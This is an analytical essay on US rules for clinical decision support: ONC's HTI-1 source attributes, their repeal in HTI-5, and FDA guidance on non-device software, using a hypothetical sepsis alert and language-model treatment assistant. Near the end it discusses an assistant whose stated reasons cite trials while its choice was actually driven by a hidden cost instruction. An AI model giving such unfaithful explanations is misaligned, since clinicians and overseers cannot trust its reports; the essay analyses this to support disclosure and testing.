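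These 11 attributes cover much of what a hospital would most want to know, including whether the tool works outside the data that produced it, whether patients do better, and what happens when the tool changes. A company can mark all of them as unavailable and still comply. It must add the information if it later obtains it, but it does not have to run tests to get it. During the consultation, one commenter warned that companies might avoid producing data that could show bias. ONC replied that only certain attributes could be missing. This limits the problem, but companies still have an incentive to avoid producing such data.

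Disclosure of the other 20 attributes is not guaranteed either. ONC accepted that a company using a model from a published paper may be unable to describe the training data because it has no access to it. *Decision support interventions* extends this allowance to other cases, especially older tools. If a company cannot find the information after "due diligence", its software should show "Unknown".

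ONC set no minimum standard for performance or fairness and did not specify how companies should measure them. A sepsis model could do badly in tests and remain in certified software, provided the company reported the results. ONC wanted professional societies and others to work out the best measures for each use. Leaving the choice open is reasonable for a rule that covers everything from tumour detection to appointment scheduling, but it lets a company pick the measure that makes its product look best.

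ONC reviewed seventeen sets of published recommendations on what developers should report about their models to draw up the list. Developers had not always followed such recommendations voluntarily. In 2022, before HTI-1, Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for twelve widely used models from one health-record vendor with fifteen reporting guidelines, and found that it typically covered fewer than half of the recommended items. This may help explain why ONC wanted a compulsory list, but a study of one vendor from before the requirement can't show whether the list worked.

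Companies also complained that the attributes would expose trade secrets. ONC answered that medical journals already expect similar information from researchers, but it promised that companies would not have to give details of a model's internal parameters or of how they defined its inputs and outputs. The exception for definitions covers some choices that involve value judgments. For example, the sepsis alert's vendor could describe the output as a risk of sepsis without revealing whether it had identified past cases from billing codes or from laboratory results.

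### Who can read the answers

Certified software must let a "limited set of identified users" open the attributes. The hospital chooses these users, who might include front-line clinicians or only the staff who make purchasing decisions. ONC had proposed that users get the information through a direct display or a link, but dropped this after some commenters worried about cluttered screens. No one has to read the attributes, though ONC called reading them good practice because a discriminatory tool could put a hospital in breach of civil rights law.

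A hospital that already runs the software can read the entries before it turns on a tool, but one still choosing between health-record companies is not yet a user, so it would have to ask for them.

ONC also declined to make companies publish the attributes, saying that it might reconsider once the industry had more experience. Hospitals may discuss them in public because ONC treats them as part of what users see, but a company can still restrict discussion of the algorithm's mathematics. ONC suggested that patients' legal right to see their own medical information could include the source attributes of a tool that influenced their care, though a patient would first have to know that the hospital had used such a tool.

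### Risk management and attestation

For each predictive tool it supplies, a health-record company must also analyse and reduce risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. It must have policies for acquiring, managing and using data. It must publish a summary of this work online, where anyone can open it without registering or meeting other conditions. The summary is the only part of the required information that patients, journalists and competing vendors can all read.

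ONC gives companies a lot of freedom over what the summary contains. They can apply "different levels of rigor" to different tools and choose how much detail to give. They need not disclose code, "model tuning", or how they selected and defined individual inputs and outputs. ONC made these exceptions to protect intellectual property, and probably had ordinary technical settings in mind. But a vendor could reasonably describe a language model's post-training as tuning, and so leave out the stage at which its raters rewarded cheaper treatments.

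To certify its software, the company attests to its certification body that the software meets the requirement. No test is required, and there is no test tool or procedure. The body must review the public risk summary before it issues a certificate and may ask for further documents, but it does not have to compare the 31 descriptions with the model. A company could lose its certificate for a false attestation, but a vague entry is much safer because the rule sets no measure or level of detail for officials to check it against.

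The hospital can also edit the entries, for example to add results from its own tests. The health-record company is not responsible for the accuracy of anything that users change. Someone reading an entry later would therefore need to know who wrote it.

### What a hospital would learn about the sepsis alert

If a health-record company supplies a sepsis alert, the hospital will learn who built the model, which patients it is for and how the vendor chose the training data. It will also see some measure of how well the model performed on test data.

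The hospital should also learn something about the group adjustment. The company must describe how it manages or reduces bias, which clearly includes lowering the threshold for patients whose risk the model underestimates. But a sentence such as "we adjust alert settings to improve performance across patient groups" might be enough. The hospital could not tell from it which group had the lower threshold, or whether patients in that group with a 4% score really had a 6% risk. The fairness results could show whether the scores were too low, if the company chose to compare predicted risk with actual cases in each group.

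Disclosure also depends on the kind of group a model adjusts for. Companies must report whether a model uses any of nine types of personal data, including race, sex, date of birth and social circumstances. After a 2025 executive order, certified software no longer has to support data on sexual orientation or gender identity, so it is doubtful that companies must still report using them. An adjustment for patients on dialysis may not appear in the demographic attributes at all, and the hospital would depend on the general description of fairness.

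No attribute names the alert threshold, the ratio of harms it implies or the cap on alerts. A hospital's lawyer could still argue that the company must disclose them. One argument relies on the attribute "description of value that the intervention produces as an output", where "value" means a quantity. If the output is the alert, a complete description would explain when it fires and so include the 6% threshold. However, ONC's example of an output was the likelihood that a patient would return to hospital after discharge, and ONC made clear that it expected little detail. A company that described the output as "a probability of sepsis" would follow that example.

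The vendor might also try to withhold the threshold by claiming it is a model parameter. This defence is weak because the threshold is not part of the model, and the vendor could change it without retraining.

The lawyer has a better argument with the performance attributes. The share of septic patients that the alert catches and the share of alerts that are correct both depend on the threshold, so a company that reports either figure would normally state the threshold as well. A hospital could use both figures to estimate its workload. If the product caught 45 of 50 septic patients and 15% of its alerts were correct, nurses would deal with between five and six false alarms for every patient caught. But the company can report the AUROC instead, which is the same at every threshold. Even with the two more useful figures, a hospital could not work out the implied ratio of harms without the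 threshold.

The hospital's strongest claim is to information about the cap, because the company must describe known risks and limitations and cannot honestly mark this one as unknown when the vendor designed it. A careful company would disclose the cap, if only to protect itself from a lawsuit. A less careful one might write that the product "may not identify every patient with sepsis", which is true of all sepsis alerts and does not reveal that a cap exists.

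The choice of test data could also hide the alert cap. If the vendor tests the model on old records, it will probably count every score above the threshold as an alert, including those the cap would have blocked. The reported figures would then be better than the model's actual performance on the ward. A test on local data that counted only the alerts nurses received would show the difference, but the vendor may mark local results as unavailable.

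Certified software must let selected users add their own attributes, so a hospital could create fields for the threshold and the cap and ask the vendor to complete them, but the vendor is not required to do so. For rule-based alerts, the software must also let clinicians record feedback and let the hospital export it along with the action they took. ONC did not extend this requirement to predictive tools, although the same records would help a hospital decide whether nurses really ignore sepsis alerts after the twentieth of the day.

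### What a hospital would learn about the treatment assistant

The treatment assistant also counts as a predictive tool, because it is a language model that recommends treatments. If a health-record company supplies it, the funding source may be the most revealing attribute. If an insurer paid for the technical work of building the assistant, the company must disclose this, and the hospital could ask what the insurer expected in return. The attribute does not clearly cover later payments, such as a share of the savings from cheaper prescriptions. It also does not guarantee that hidden sponsorship will come to light, since certified software already had to support a similar attribute for rule-based alerts when a drug maker paid for Practice Fusion's pain alert.

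The description of intended use could also reveal the preference for lower-cost care. If the vendor designed the assistant partly to save money, a candid entry would list that purpose. But "suggests treatment options based on current evidence" would also be accurate, though incomplete. The vendor could defend it by pointing out that the assistant considers cost only when the evidence for the options is close.

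The preference can enter the product at several layers, and the attributes fit them poorly:

| Layer | Nearest attribute | What the company could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training text of the underlying model | Criteria for including and excluding training data | Most of it, if the model's developer will not share the details |
| Post-training | The same criteria, or ways of managing bias | The instruction that told raters to reward cheaper drugs |
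| System prompt | Intended use | The sentence about cost |
| Library that the assistant searches | None | Whether the price list belongs to the hospital or an insurer |
| Output filters | Known limitations | The deletion of the second-best option |
| Replacement of the underlying model | How and how often the company updates the tool | Everything, by marking the attribute as unavailable |

The argument for fuller disclosure is strongest for post-training. Answers that raters have ranked are training data in the ordinary sense, so the company should describe how the vendor chose them. Even a thorough description, listing the medical specialties and types of question, could leave out how the raters decided which answer was better. The argument is weaker for the system prompt, which is not training data because the model reads it each time it answers a question but does not learn from it.

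The rule can require less disclosure for a more complicated product, as with the treatment assistant's search library. A simple reminder that follows a clinical guideline must cite that guideline. ONC considered requiring the same of predictive tools but dropped the idea because many of them have no single publication behind them. That makes sense for a sepsis model, but the treatment assistant may look up the same guideline the reminder uses, and the vendor does not have to name it. Some assistants cite their sources in each reply, which helps a clinician check that reply but does not show which sources the vendor left out of the library.

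If a language model takes only free text as input, ONC allows the company to state that race, ethnicity, language and several other variables "were not included" in its training data. The statement means only that the data had no separate fields for these variables. Doctors' notes often mention a patient's race, first language or housing problems, and a model can learn from those mentions. A hospital reading the entry might wrongly conclude that the model could not treat patients differently based on these variables. The allowance should not apply if the model also reads structured parts of the health record, such as a coded entry for ethnicity.

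The performance attributes suit the sepsis alert much better than the treatment assistant. The company must report validity in test data "derived from the same source as the initial training data". For a sepsis model, this usually means patient records that come from the same hospitals but were not used in training. A language model's initial training data are a vast collection of text, so a literal answer would report how well the model predicts the next word in similar text. The company would more likely report a score on medical exam questions. These normally have one correct answer, so the assistant could get them all right and still follow the vendor's preference for the cheaper drug whenever two treatments are both acceptable.

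ONC described the 31 attributes as a minimum and encouraged companies to add others that suited language models. It also agreed that people should evaluate such models for each specific use. A health-record company could have added the system prompt, the raters' instructions or a test of close cases to its entry for the treatment assistant, but it could have met the requirement without them.

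## The 2026 repeal of the source attributes

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed abolishing most of this requirement in the draft HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC, 2025). Vendors' duty to keep their descriptions under review had begun less than a year earlier, on January 1, 2025 (ONC, 2023). The public had until February 27, 2026 to comment, and ONC released the final rule on October 26.

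Most of HTI-5 has little to do with AI. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), carries out two 2025 executive orders, one on deregulation and one on rules that hinder competition. ONC also wants to rebuild certification around FHIR, a standard that lets different companies' health software exchange data. A search of the final text for "artificial intelligence" may miss passages that use "super intelligence", the administration's new name for it.

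ONC narrowed its proposal considerably after the consultation but still repealed the AI source attributes. It had first planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise another seven. The hospitals' national association, AHA (2026), called the timetable for those 41 changes "not feasible". The final rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged, and ONC postponed its decisions on information blocking, the obstruction of health data exchange (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) described the result as significantly scaled back.

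### What goes and what stays

The decision support criterion itself survives in a shorter form. Pennic identifies the paragraphs that ONC deleted:

| Provision | What it requires now | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 170.315(b)(11)(i) to (iii) | Software can run decision support, and selected users can choose which tools to turn on | Stays |
| 170.315(b)(11)(iv) | Software supports the source attributes | Goes |
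| 170.315(b)(11)(v) | Selected users can read, edit and add attributes | Goes |
| 170.315(b)(11)(vi) | The company manages the risks of its predictive tools | Goes |
| 170.402(b)(4) | The company regularly reviews its attributes and risk management | Goes |

The change, which Pennic describes as the end of AI model cards, probably affects simpler tools too. Paragraph (iv) also lists 13 attributes for rule-based tools, including the guideline behind a reminder and who funded it. *Decision support interventions* states that paragraph (v) gives users access to both lists. If ONC deleted both paragraphs entirely, certified software no longer has to show who paid for a rule-based alert, the kind of tool involved in the Practice Fusion case. But Pennic discusses only predictive tools, so a company that sells rule-based alerts should check the amended regulation before it removes anything.

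Hospitals would also lose the guarantee that they can record their own attributes. If a hospital has added fields for the sepsis alert's threshold and cap, or for results from its own wards, a later version of the software may not support them. The requirement for clinicians' feedback on rule-based alerts should remain, because it is in one of the criterion's earlier paragraphs. WEDI, an industry group for health data exchange, said the proposal would leave the criterion with "limited capabilities".

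### What binds vendors until December 28

HTI-5 takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few amendments that GAO says take effect on January 1, 2027. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the decision support change under the main effective date, and Nonalgorithmic gives December 28 for the final version. If the change took effect on January 1 instead, vendors would have to comply with the existing requirements for only four more days.

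Until then, health-record companies must keep providing the attributes, managing the risks of their predictive tools and publishing the risk summary. WEDI mentions a March 2025 decision by regulators to use enforcement discretion, which means not enforcing a rule they plan to change. That decision concerns the data that software records about patients' demographics and does not excuse companies from providing the source attributes.

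A company that neglects its entries this month runs little risk, because enforcement normally starts with a plan to correct the fault, and the requirement would probably expire before anyone agreed on the plan. A hospital that wants the information should copy the entries and the public risk summary now.

Some source attribute entries may stay on screen for years. According to TechTarget, WEDI warned that developers may leave their products unchanged at first and remove older features later, once certification no longer requires them. An outdated entry could mislead a hospital more than a missing one. If the treatment assistant's vendor switches to a different language model in March, an entry from December will still describe the previous model, and the hospital may not notice.

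### Whether anyone read them

ONC's first reason for the repeal was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. Nonalgorithmic reports this without a figure, but the claim is plausible because HTI-1 let hospitals leave front-line staff off the list of users. If a hospital gave access only to its AI committee, its clinicians would never open a card, even if the committee read every one.

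According to Nonalgorithmic, most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some argued, as the essay does, that the real readers of the source attributes were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. The number of objections is weak evidence of how much the attributes were used, because people who dislike a change have more reason to comment.

Other evidence of use is weak. WEDI said it had heard that physicians found decision support interventions "to be a valuable component", which may refer to the alerts rather than the descriptions behind them. The National Rural Health Association said it had supported HTI-1 partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent. This shows that rural providers wanted the information, but not that they used it.

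Better evidence would come from the software's access logs, broken down by users' jobs, and from hospitals' purchasing records. The most useful figure would be how often hospitals rejected a tool, changed a setting or questioned a vendor after reading an entry. Even that would have been hard to judge by December 2025, because hospitals often keep the same health-record software for many years and some may not have considered a new predictive tool in the requirement's first year.

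ONC's argument is a good reason to stop making companies build screens for clinicians, but a weaker reason to stop making them write the descriptions. ONC could have replaced the screens with a document that the company sends to the hospital before the hospital turns on a tool. That would have suited the readers the commenters described and spared companies some of the software work.

### The burden and the $1.55 billion

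The second reason was that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Developers had complained about this for years. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* (December 2024) reported that their concerns included the amount of work that AI transparency required and the tight deadlines. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record companies, welcomed it in general terms and was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its short statement did not mention the source attributes.

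HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule. It is also a present value, meaning the worth today of savings that continue forever. Pennic gives the annual saving as $108.1 million and the discount rate, which makes later savings count for less, as 7%. The present value of a constant annual sum that never ends is the sum divided by the rate:

$108.1 million / 0.07 = about $1.54 billion

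The small difference from the official total probably comes from rounding or the starting date. The annual figure is more useful. It combines the savings from 14 removed criteria, seven revised ones and other changes to the programme, and Pennic does not say how much comes from the source attributes. Dividing it equally among the 21 criteria would give about $5 million a year each, but the real share could be much larger or smaller, since describing and reviewing dozens of AI tools takes more work than maintaining a simple function.

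The annual figure of $108.1 million sets an upper limit on the saving. Even if all of it came from the source attributes, which is impossible, the saving would be about $18,000 a year for each of the roughly 6,000 US hospitals. A hospital would spend the same amount if it used 20 predictive tools and its staff, at $90 an hour, spent ten hours a year per tool getting the same information from vendors. These staffing numbers are invented, and vendors can reuse their answers, but each hospital would still have to ask for information that a company could write down once for all its customers. AHIMA, the association for people who manage health records, warned that some of the changes in HTI-5 could shift administrative work to users, though it was not writing specifically about the source attributes.

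The companies' argument about fairness between competitors is stronger. HTI-1 did not require vendors that sold directly to hospitals to disclose source attributes, so it could have discouraged health-record companies from offering other firms' tools, especially those of small firms that had never documented their training data. The repeal removes this difference in requirements. Extending the requirement to vendors that sell directly would also have removed it, but the certification programme covers only companies that seek certification.

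Tom Keane, the head of ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling", according to Nonalgorithmic. The source attributes do not seem to have been a ceiling, since they set no standard for performance and companies were free to add more.

### Leaving safety to other rules

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. That argument is reasonable for a tool the FDA has reviewed as a medical device, because the company has already had to give the agency evidence about it. But many decision support tools in health records fall outside device review, as Nonalgorithmic points out, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule for those tools.

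That rule applies to the hospital, not the vendor. To follow it, a hospital needs to know whether a tool uses information such as race or sex, and the source attributes were one way to find out. The repeal therefore takes away information hospitals could use to follow one of the rules that ONC expects will protect patients.

Nondiscrimination law also covers only some of the harm that a vendor's choices can cause. The sepsis alert's cap puts patients at risk if they deteriorate late on a busy day, whatever their race or sex. A preference for cheaper drugs may harm patients without treating any protected group worse than another. ACP (2026), which represents specialists in adult medicine, warned that the HTI-5 proposals as a whole risked "shifting liability to physicians". The repeal could add to that risk if physicians remain responsible for acting on a tool's advice but their hospitals know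 less about its limits.

ONC's argument about clinicians is probably true but concerns the wrong readers. Its argument about cost is plausible, though the $1.55 billion figure is little help in judging this change. Its argument about other regulators is the weakest, at least for tools that the FDA does not review. The repeal would be easier to defend on the ground that the attributes were too vague for a hospital to learn much from them about how a vendor had tuned its product, but Nonalgorithmic does not list this among ONC's reasons.

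### What the buyers of the two products lose

A hospital that gets the sepsis alert through its health-record company loses its right to a description of the training data, the approach to fairness and at least some test results. The repeal changes little for the 6% threshold, which the hospital never had a clear right to know, but it matters more for the cap, which counted as a known limitation. After December 28, a hospital that discovers an undisclosed cap can no longer argue that the company broke a certification rule by leaving it out. It would have to rely on a promise in its contract or a law against misleading customers.

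For the treatment assistant, the hospital loses less information about tuning because it had little to begin with. The most useful item it loses is the funding source, which could have shown that an insurer paid for the technical work.

The hospital also loses the prospect of a more comprehensive list. ONC had called the list a minimum, and a later version could have covered system prompts and post-training. Without the list, ONC would have to start again with a new rule.

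A hospital that buys either product directly from its vendor had no right to information before the repeal, so it loses no rights. People outside hospitals lose the public risk summary, which could be very general but at least let a journalist check whether a company claimed to test its tools for bias.

HTI-5 does not change ONC's limits on gag clauses, so hospitals can still tell each other about problems with certified software. This may help a small hospital that lacks the staff to test a product or the bargaining power to demand answers.

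Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. This would restore most of what the repeal removes and could also bind vendors that HTI-1 never covered. But the list omits the alert threshold, the cap, the system prompt and the instructions to raters, so the buyers of these two products would need to add them.

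## FDA rules for decision support that is not a medical device

ONC expected the FDA to oversee the safety of algorithms once the source attributes were gone, but Congress had put much decision support software outside the FDA's authority in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. Under the Act, software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, and the vendor can sell it without FDA review. One criterion depends on what the vendor tells clinicians, which gives vendors a reason to disclose.

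### The four criteria

The law is brief, and the FDA explains its interpretation in guidance. The current version, FDA (2026), contains dozens of examples, including those in this table. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being regulated as a device.

| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs: it does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes |
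| 2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information | Matches a patient's diagnosis to a practice guideline | Suggests treatments from a file of the patient's genetic variants |
| 3. Recommendations: it supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct it | Gives a doctor a prioritised list of glaucoma treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
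| 4. Independent review: the professional can check the basis of each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software | Ranks cancer drugs and shows the studies and the basis of the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies or the ones that best match the patient |

Most of the FDA's 32 examples of devices fail more than one criterion, and the glucose monitor software fails all four. None fails on information alone. The FDA treats the first two criteria as a pair, with one describing the data that make software a device and the other describing the data that do not.

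The law applies to each function separately, so a health-record package can contain drug-interaction warnings that the FDA does not regulate and an alarm that it does regulate. After public notice and comment, the Secretary of HHS can bring an exempt function back under device rules by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

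The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued the new version on January 29 with a minor correction. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer, which the FDA regarded in 2022 as a device because it did not offer a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the non-device criteria.

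Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The software still fails the third criterion and legally remains a device, so the FDA could change its mind, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns vendors that this discretion does not cover every single answer. If a second treatment would also be appropriate, the FDA still intends to regulate software that shows only one as a device. Hardian Health also asks how a vendor could show that no second option exists.

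The FDA deleted a 2022 statement that a risk score for a specific disease fails the third criterion. One of its new examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software, but it would if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that nobody can tell where the line falls between these two cases.

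The FDA moved its discussion of time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth. It reasons that a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which it expects to be worse in urgent situations. Hardian Health concludes that the move did not change the FDA's position on urgent software.

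Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the revisions as incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor. Both descriptions can be right, because companies that sell long-range risk scores gained a lot from the revisions, while those that sell urgent alarms gained almost nothing.

### What a clinician should be able to review

Independent review is the only criterion that depends on what a vendor tells clinicians. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling cover the following:

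| Subject | What the clinician should be able to find |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use, the professionals who should use the software and the patients it is for |
| Inputs | The medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it must be |
| Logic | A plain summary of the general approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning |
| Data sets | Enough about the data to judge whether they represent the clinician's own patients, and whether the developer kept development and validation data separate |
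| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable |
| Limits for this patient | Missing, corrupted or unexpected data, and anything else known or unknown that should affect the decision |

The vendor should also identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version, and help the clinician see how the software applied its logic to the patient. The FDA recommends providing this information however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. Vendors can put the most useful information first and further detail elsewhere to avoid overwhelming clinicians. Gonzalez and Newberger read the new wording as a sign that the FDA wants less detail than it did in 2022, and expect companies with trade secrets to welcome the change.

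One of the FDA's examples shows that the vendor must still disclose a fair amount. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its vendor has stated the purpose, users and patients, a training set of 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and a summary of performance. The FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician cannot tell which information the software considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Identifying those variables goes further than the source attributes, which described a tool in general, not its advice about any one patient.

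### A condition that nobody checks in advance

These are non-binding recommendations on how to qualify for an exemption. Vendors may use another approach if it lets clinicians review the basis for the software's advice. Each vendor decides for itself whether its software qualifies, and does not have to file anything with the FDA or show it the explanation.

A vendor that wrongly decides its software is not a medical device is selling an unauthorised device. DLA Piper (2026) warns that misreading the guidance can have significant commercial and enforcement consequences. But the FDA would first have to notice the product, perhaps through a complaint or the vendor's own advertising, so a vague explanation is less risky in practice than one would expect from the law.

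Hospitals cannot enforce the criterion either, because the Act gives them no right to the explanation, but they can still use the criterion when buying software. Unlike the source attributes, it applies to vendors that sell directly to hospitals, and HTI-5 does not affect it. A purchasing team can ask whether the vendor considers its product a device. If the vendor says no, the team can request the material that lets clinicians review the product's recommendations, and a vendor with nothing to send has a weak claim to the exemption.

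### The sepsis alert

The sepsis alert would be a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. In the FDA's view, such software gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports an urgent decision, so it fails the criteria on recommendations and independent review.

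The sepsis alert's inputs may also be a problem. Another product that the FDA classifies as a device checks hourly pulse and oxygen measurements for signs of deterioration, and the FDA considers those measurements a pattern. The sepsis alert also runs every hour. If nurses measure vital signs only a few times a day, the vendor could argue that the model uses separate measurements, but the alarm would still be a problem. Replacing the alarm with a silent score would probably not help, since the FDA still regulates a heart risk score that covers only the next 24 hours.

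The vendor must therefore follow the device rules, and the recommendations on independent review do not apply to it. They would matter if the vendor also sold software that estimated which patients would return with sepsis within 90 days of leaving hospital and told a nurse whom to call. Suppose this software used the same 6% and 4% thresholds, with the lower one for one group, and listed at most twenty patients a day. It might qualify for enforcement discretion, because the FDA's examples include a 90-day risk estimate after lung transplants.

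Its vendor would have a hard time justifying not disclosing the threshold, because a nurse who sees only "call this patient" needs it to tell how the software applied its logic. The vendor could reply that the FDA asks for a summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic but need not. The mammogram example weakens that reply, because the FDA was not satisfied with a general account there.

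The group adjustment is also part of the basis. If two patients both score 5% and the software lists only one of them, a nurse who doesn't know about the second threshold may assume that the listed patient is sicker. A full explanation would state both thresholds, but it would not have to say why the vendor chose 6% or how many needless calls the vendor considered as bad as one missed patient.

The cap is the setting most likely to stay hidden. The law protects a clinician's ability to review the recommendations that software presents, but when the cap removes a patient from the list, there is no recommendation to review. The nurse might learn of the cap from the validation results if the vendor tested the product with the cap on and disclosed that.

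### The treatment assistant

Whether the treatment assistant counts as a medical device depends on how it presents its advice. The diabetes patient could reasonably take either the cheap sulfonylurea or the more expensive SGLT2 inhibitor, so the FDA's new tolerance for software that recommends a single option should not apply.

| What the clinician sees | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Only the sulfonylurea | A device, because another appropriate option exists |
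| Both drugs, with the sulfonylurea first, and citations to trials but no mention of cost | Probably a device, because the basis of the ranking is missing |
| Both drugs, with the sulfonylurea first because it costs less, and the trials and side effects of each | Probably not a device, if the vendor also explains the data, validation and limits |

A filter that cuts every answer to one recommendation could therefore turn an exempt product into a device. A vendor that added the filter only to make replies shorter might not realise this. The FDA's examples of permitted single answers include software that recommends a specific antibiotic. Doctors can often choose between several antibiotics, but the FDA presents the example as a case with only one appropriate option, so citing it would give the vendor little support.

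The second row is the most important for a buyer. The FDA's example of acceptable cancer software gives the clinician "the basis of the prioritization", along with the studies that most closely match the patient. If software lists one diabetes drug first because of its cost, cost is part of that basis. This is a stronger ground for disclosing the preference than anything in the source attributes, where "intended use" came closest. It still doesn't clearly entitle the clinician to see the system prompt or the instructions to raters, because a sentence in the answer disclosing the preference might be enough.

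Decision support software can consider cost and still be exempt under the FDA's rules. The FDA's examples of exempt functions include lists of the drugs on a formulary, which are the drugs a hospital or insurer prefers, and alerts that recommend alternatives when the formulary changes. These tools influence prescribing openly, since the clinician knows that the suggestion is based on a formulary.

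The guidance does not address labelling requirements for decision support distributed by or on behalf of a drug company. It therefore does not specify what a vendor would have to disclose about a sponsorship arrangement like Practice Fusion's.

### Whether citations and reasons are the basis

Many language-model products cite studies and explain their answers, but this may not be enough for independent review. A citation can be accurate and have little to do with why the assistant chose one drug over another. For example, a trial showing that sulfonylureas lower blood sugar supports prescribing one, but it does not explain why the assistant ranked a sulfonylurea above an SGLT2 inhibitor, which also lowers blood sugar.

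Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates its recommendation, so the reasons may be a plausible justification rather than a record of how it reached its answer. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey of testing methods, recommends checking whether patient-specific advice stays stable when a question is reworded, and whether the stated reasons support the recommendation. The second check is useful but does not establish faithfulness. For example, "It has a long safety record" supports a sulfonylurea even if the model chose the drug because of an instruction about cost. Basu's small pilot found a possible sign of such a gap, since the models' answers always acknowledged the patient's values, but the models rated their advice as changing only slightly.

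The authorities that models cite may also be of limited help. In their audit of mental health advice, Flathers and colleagues found that models mentioned the FDA in 19.9% of all responses and 30% of those about medication, but rarely mentioned the bodies that write guidelines. The next word after "FDA" was "approved" or "cleared" in nine cases out of ten. Approval is easy to check, but it is not a reason to choose one approved drug over another. The audit tested models, not finished clinical products, which may cite guidelines more often if their vendors give them a library to search.

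Even with a good library, the clinician sees only the sources that the software selected. In its cancer example, the FDA also expects the vendor to explain how it selected the studies and briefly summarize each study's strength. Some products now offer part of this information. OpenEvidence, a search and answer service for clinicians, added quality grades for medical literature in July 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). These grades help a clinician judge a study, but they don't show whether the study determined the software's answer.

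The treatment assistant's vendor could check this when it tests close cases with and without the cost instruction. If the recommendation often changed but the stated reasons never mentioned cost, those reasons would be unfaithful on the point that matters most to the buyer and a poor basis for independent review, however many trials they cited.

### How makers describe their products

Makers of language-model tools tend to stress the clinician's responsibility. OpenEvidence's *Terms of Use* (2025) say the service is for "educational and informational purposes only" and is not intended "to recommend a particular product or therapy". In Apple's app store, however, the company calls its product "Clinical Decision Support" and promises that every answer is sourced and cited. It claims that 40% of US doctors use the product on an average day, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence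 app access terminated in the UK and EU*.

A product that only informs may not need the exemption, while one that supports decisions about patients must meet all four criteria to qualify for it. Device status depends on intended use, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains, so vendors have good reason to word their disclaimers carefully. The FDA can also infer intended use from advertising. Hardian Health considers the status of broad tools such as OpenEvidence unclear, because users can ask about a specific patient and get a single diagnosis.

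OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026. Its help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, says the product supports professional judgment without replacing it, and tells clinicians to verify information independently as appropriate. These phrases resemble the third and fourth criteria, but the page doesn't mention the FDA. It also says that ChatGPT automatically selects which sources to use, but the FDA's cancer example would tell a clinician more about how studies were selected.

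Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced UpToDate Expert AI as generative "clinical decision support". Outsell (2025), in a paper that Wolters Kluwer distributes, goes further and promises that doctors and nurses "can see the reasoning" and challenge its assumptions. That promise is close to a claim of independent review, but it is true only if the visible reasoning is faithful, and a marketing paper is not evidence of that.

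Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies whose products advise patients can do this less easily, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. UpDoc, which sells AI agents for patient care, announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what it called the first device software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). HHS later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* quotes a description of the clearance as a "cage built around" the model, which may explain how both statements can be true.

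### Arguments over the FDA's reading

The FDA's supporters can fairly say that the 2022 guidance asked too much. To Gonzalez and Newberger, its disclosure requirements seemed almost impossible to meet, particularly for companies that wanted to protect proprietary methods. Clinicians can't use an explanation to review a recommendation if they don't have time to read it. The criteria also concern software's purpose, not how it works, so a simple guideline tool and a language model that do the same job face the same test.

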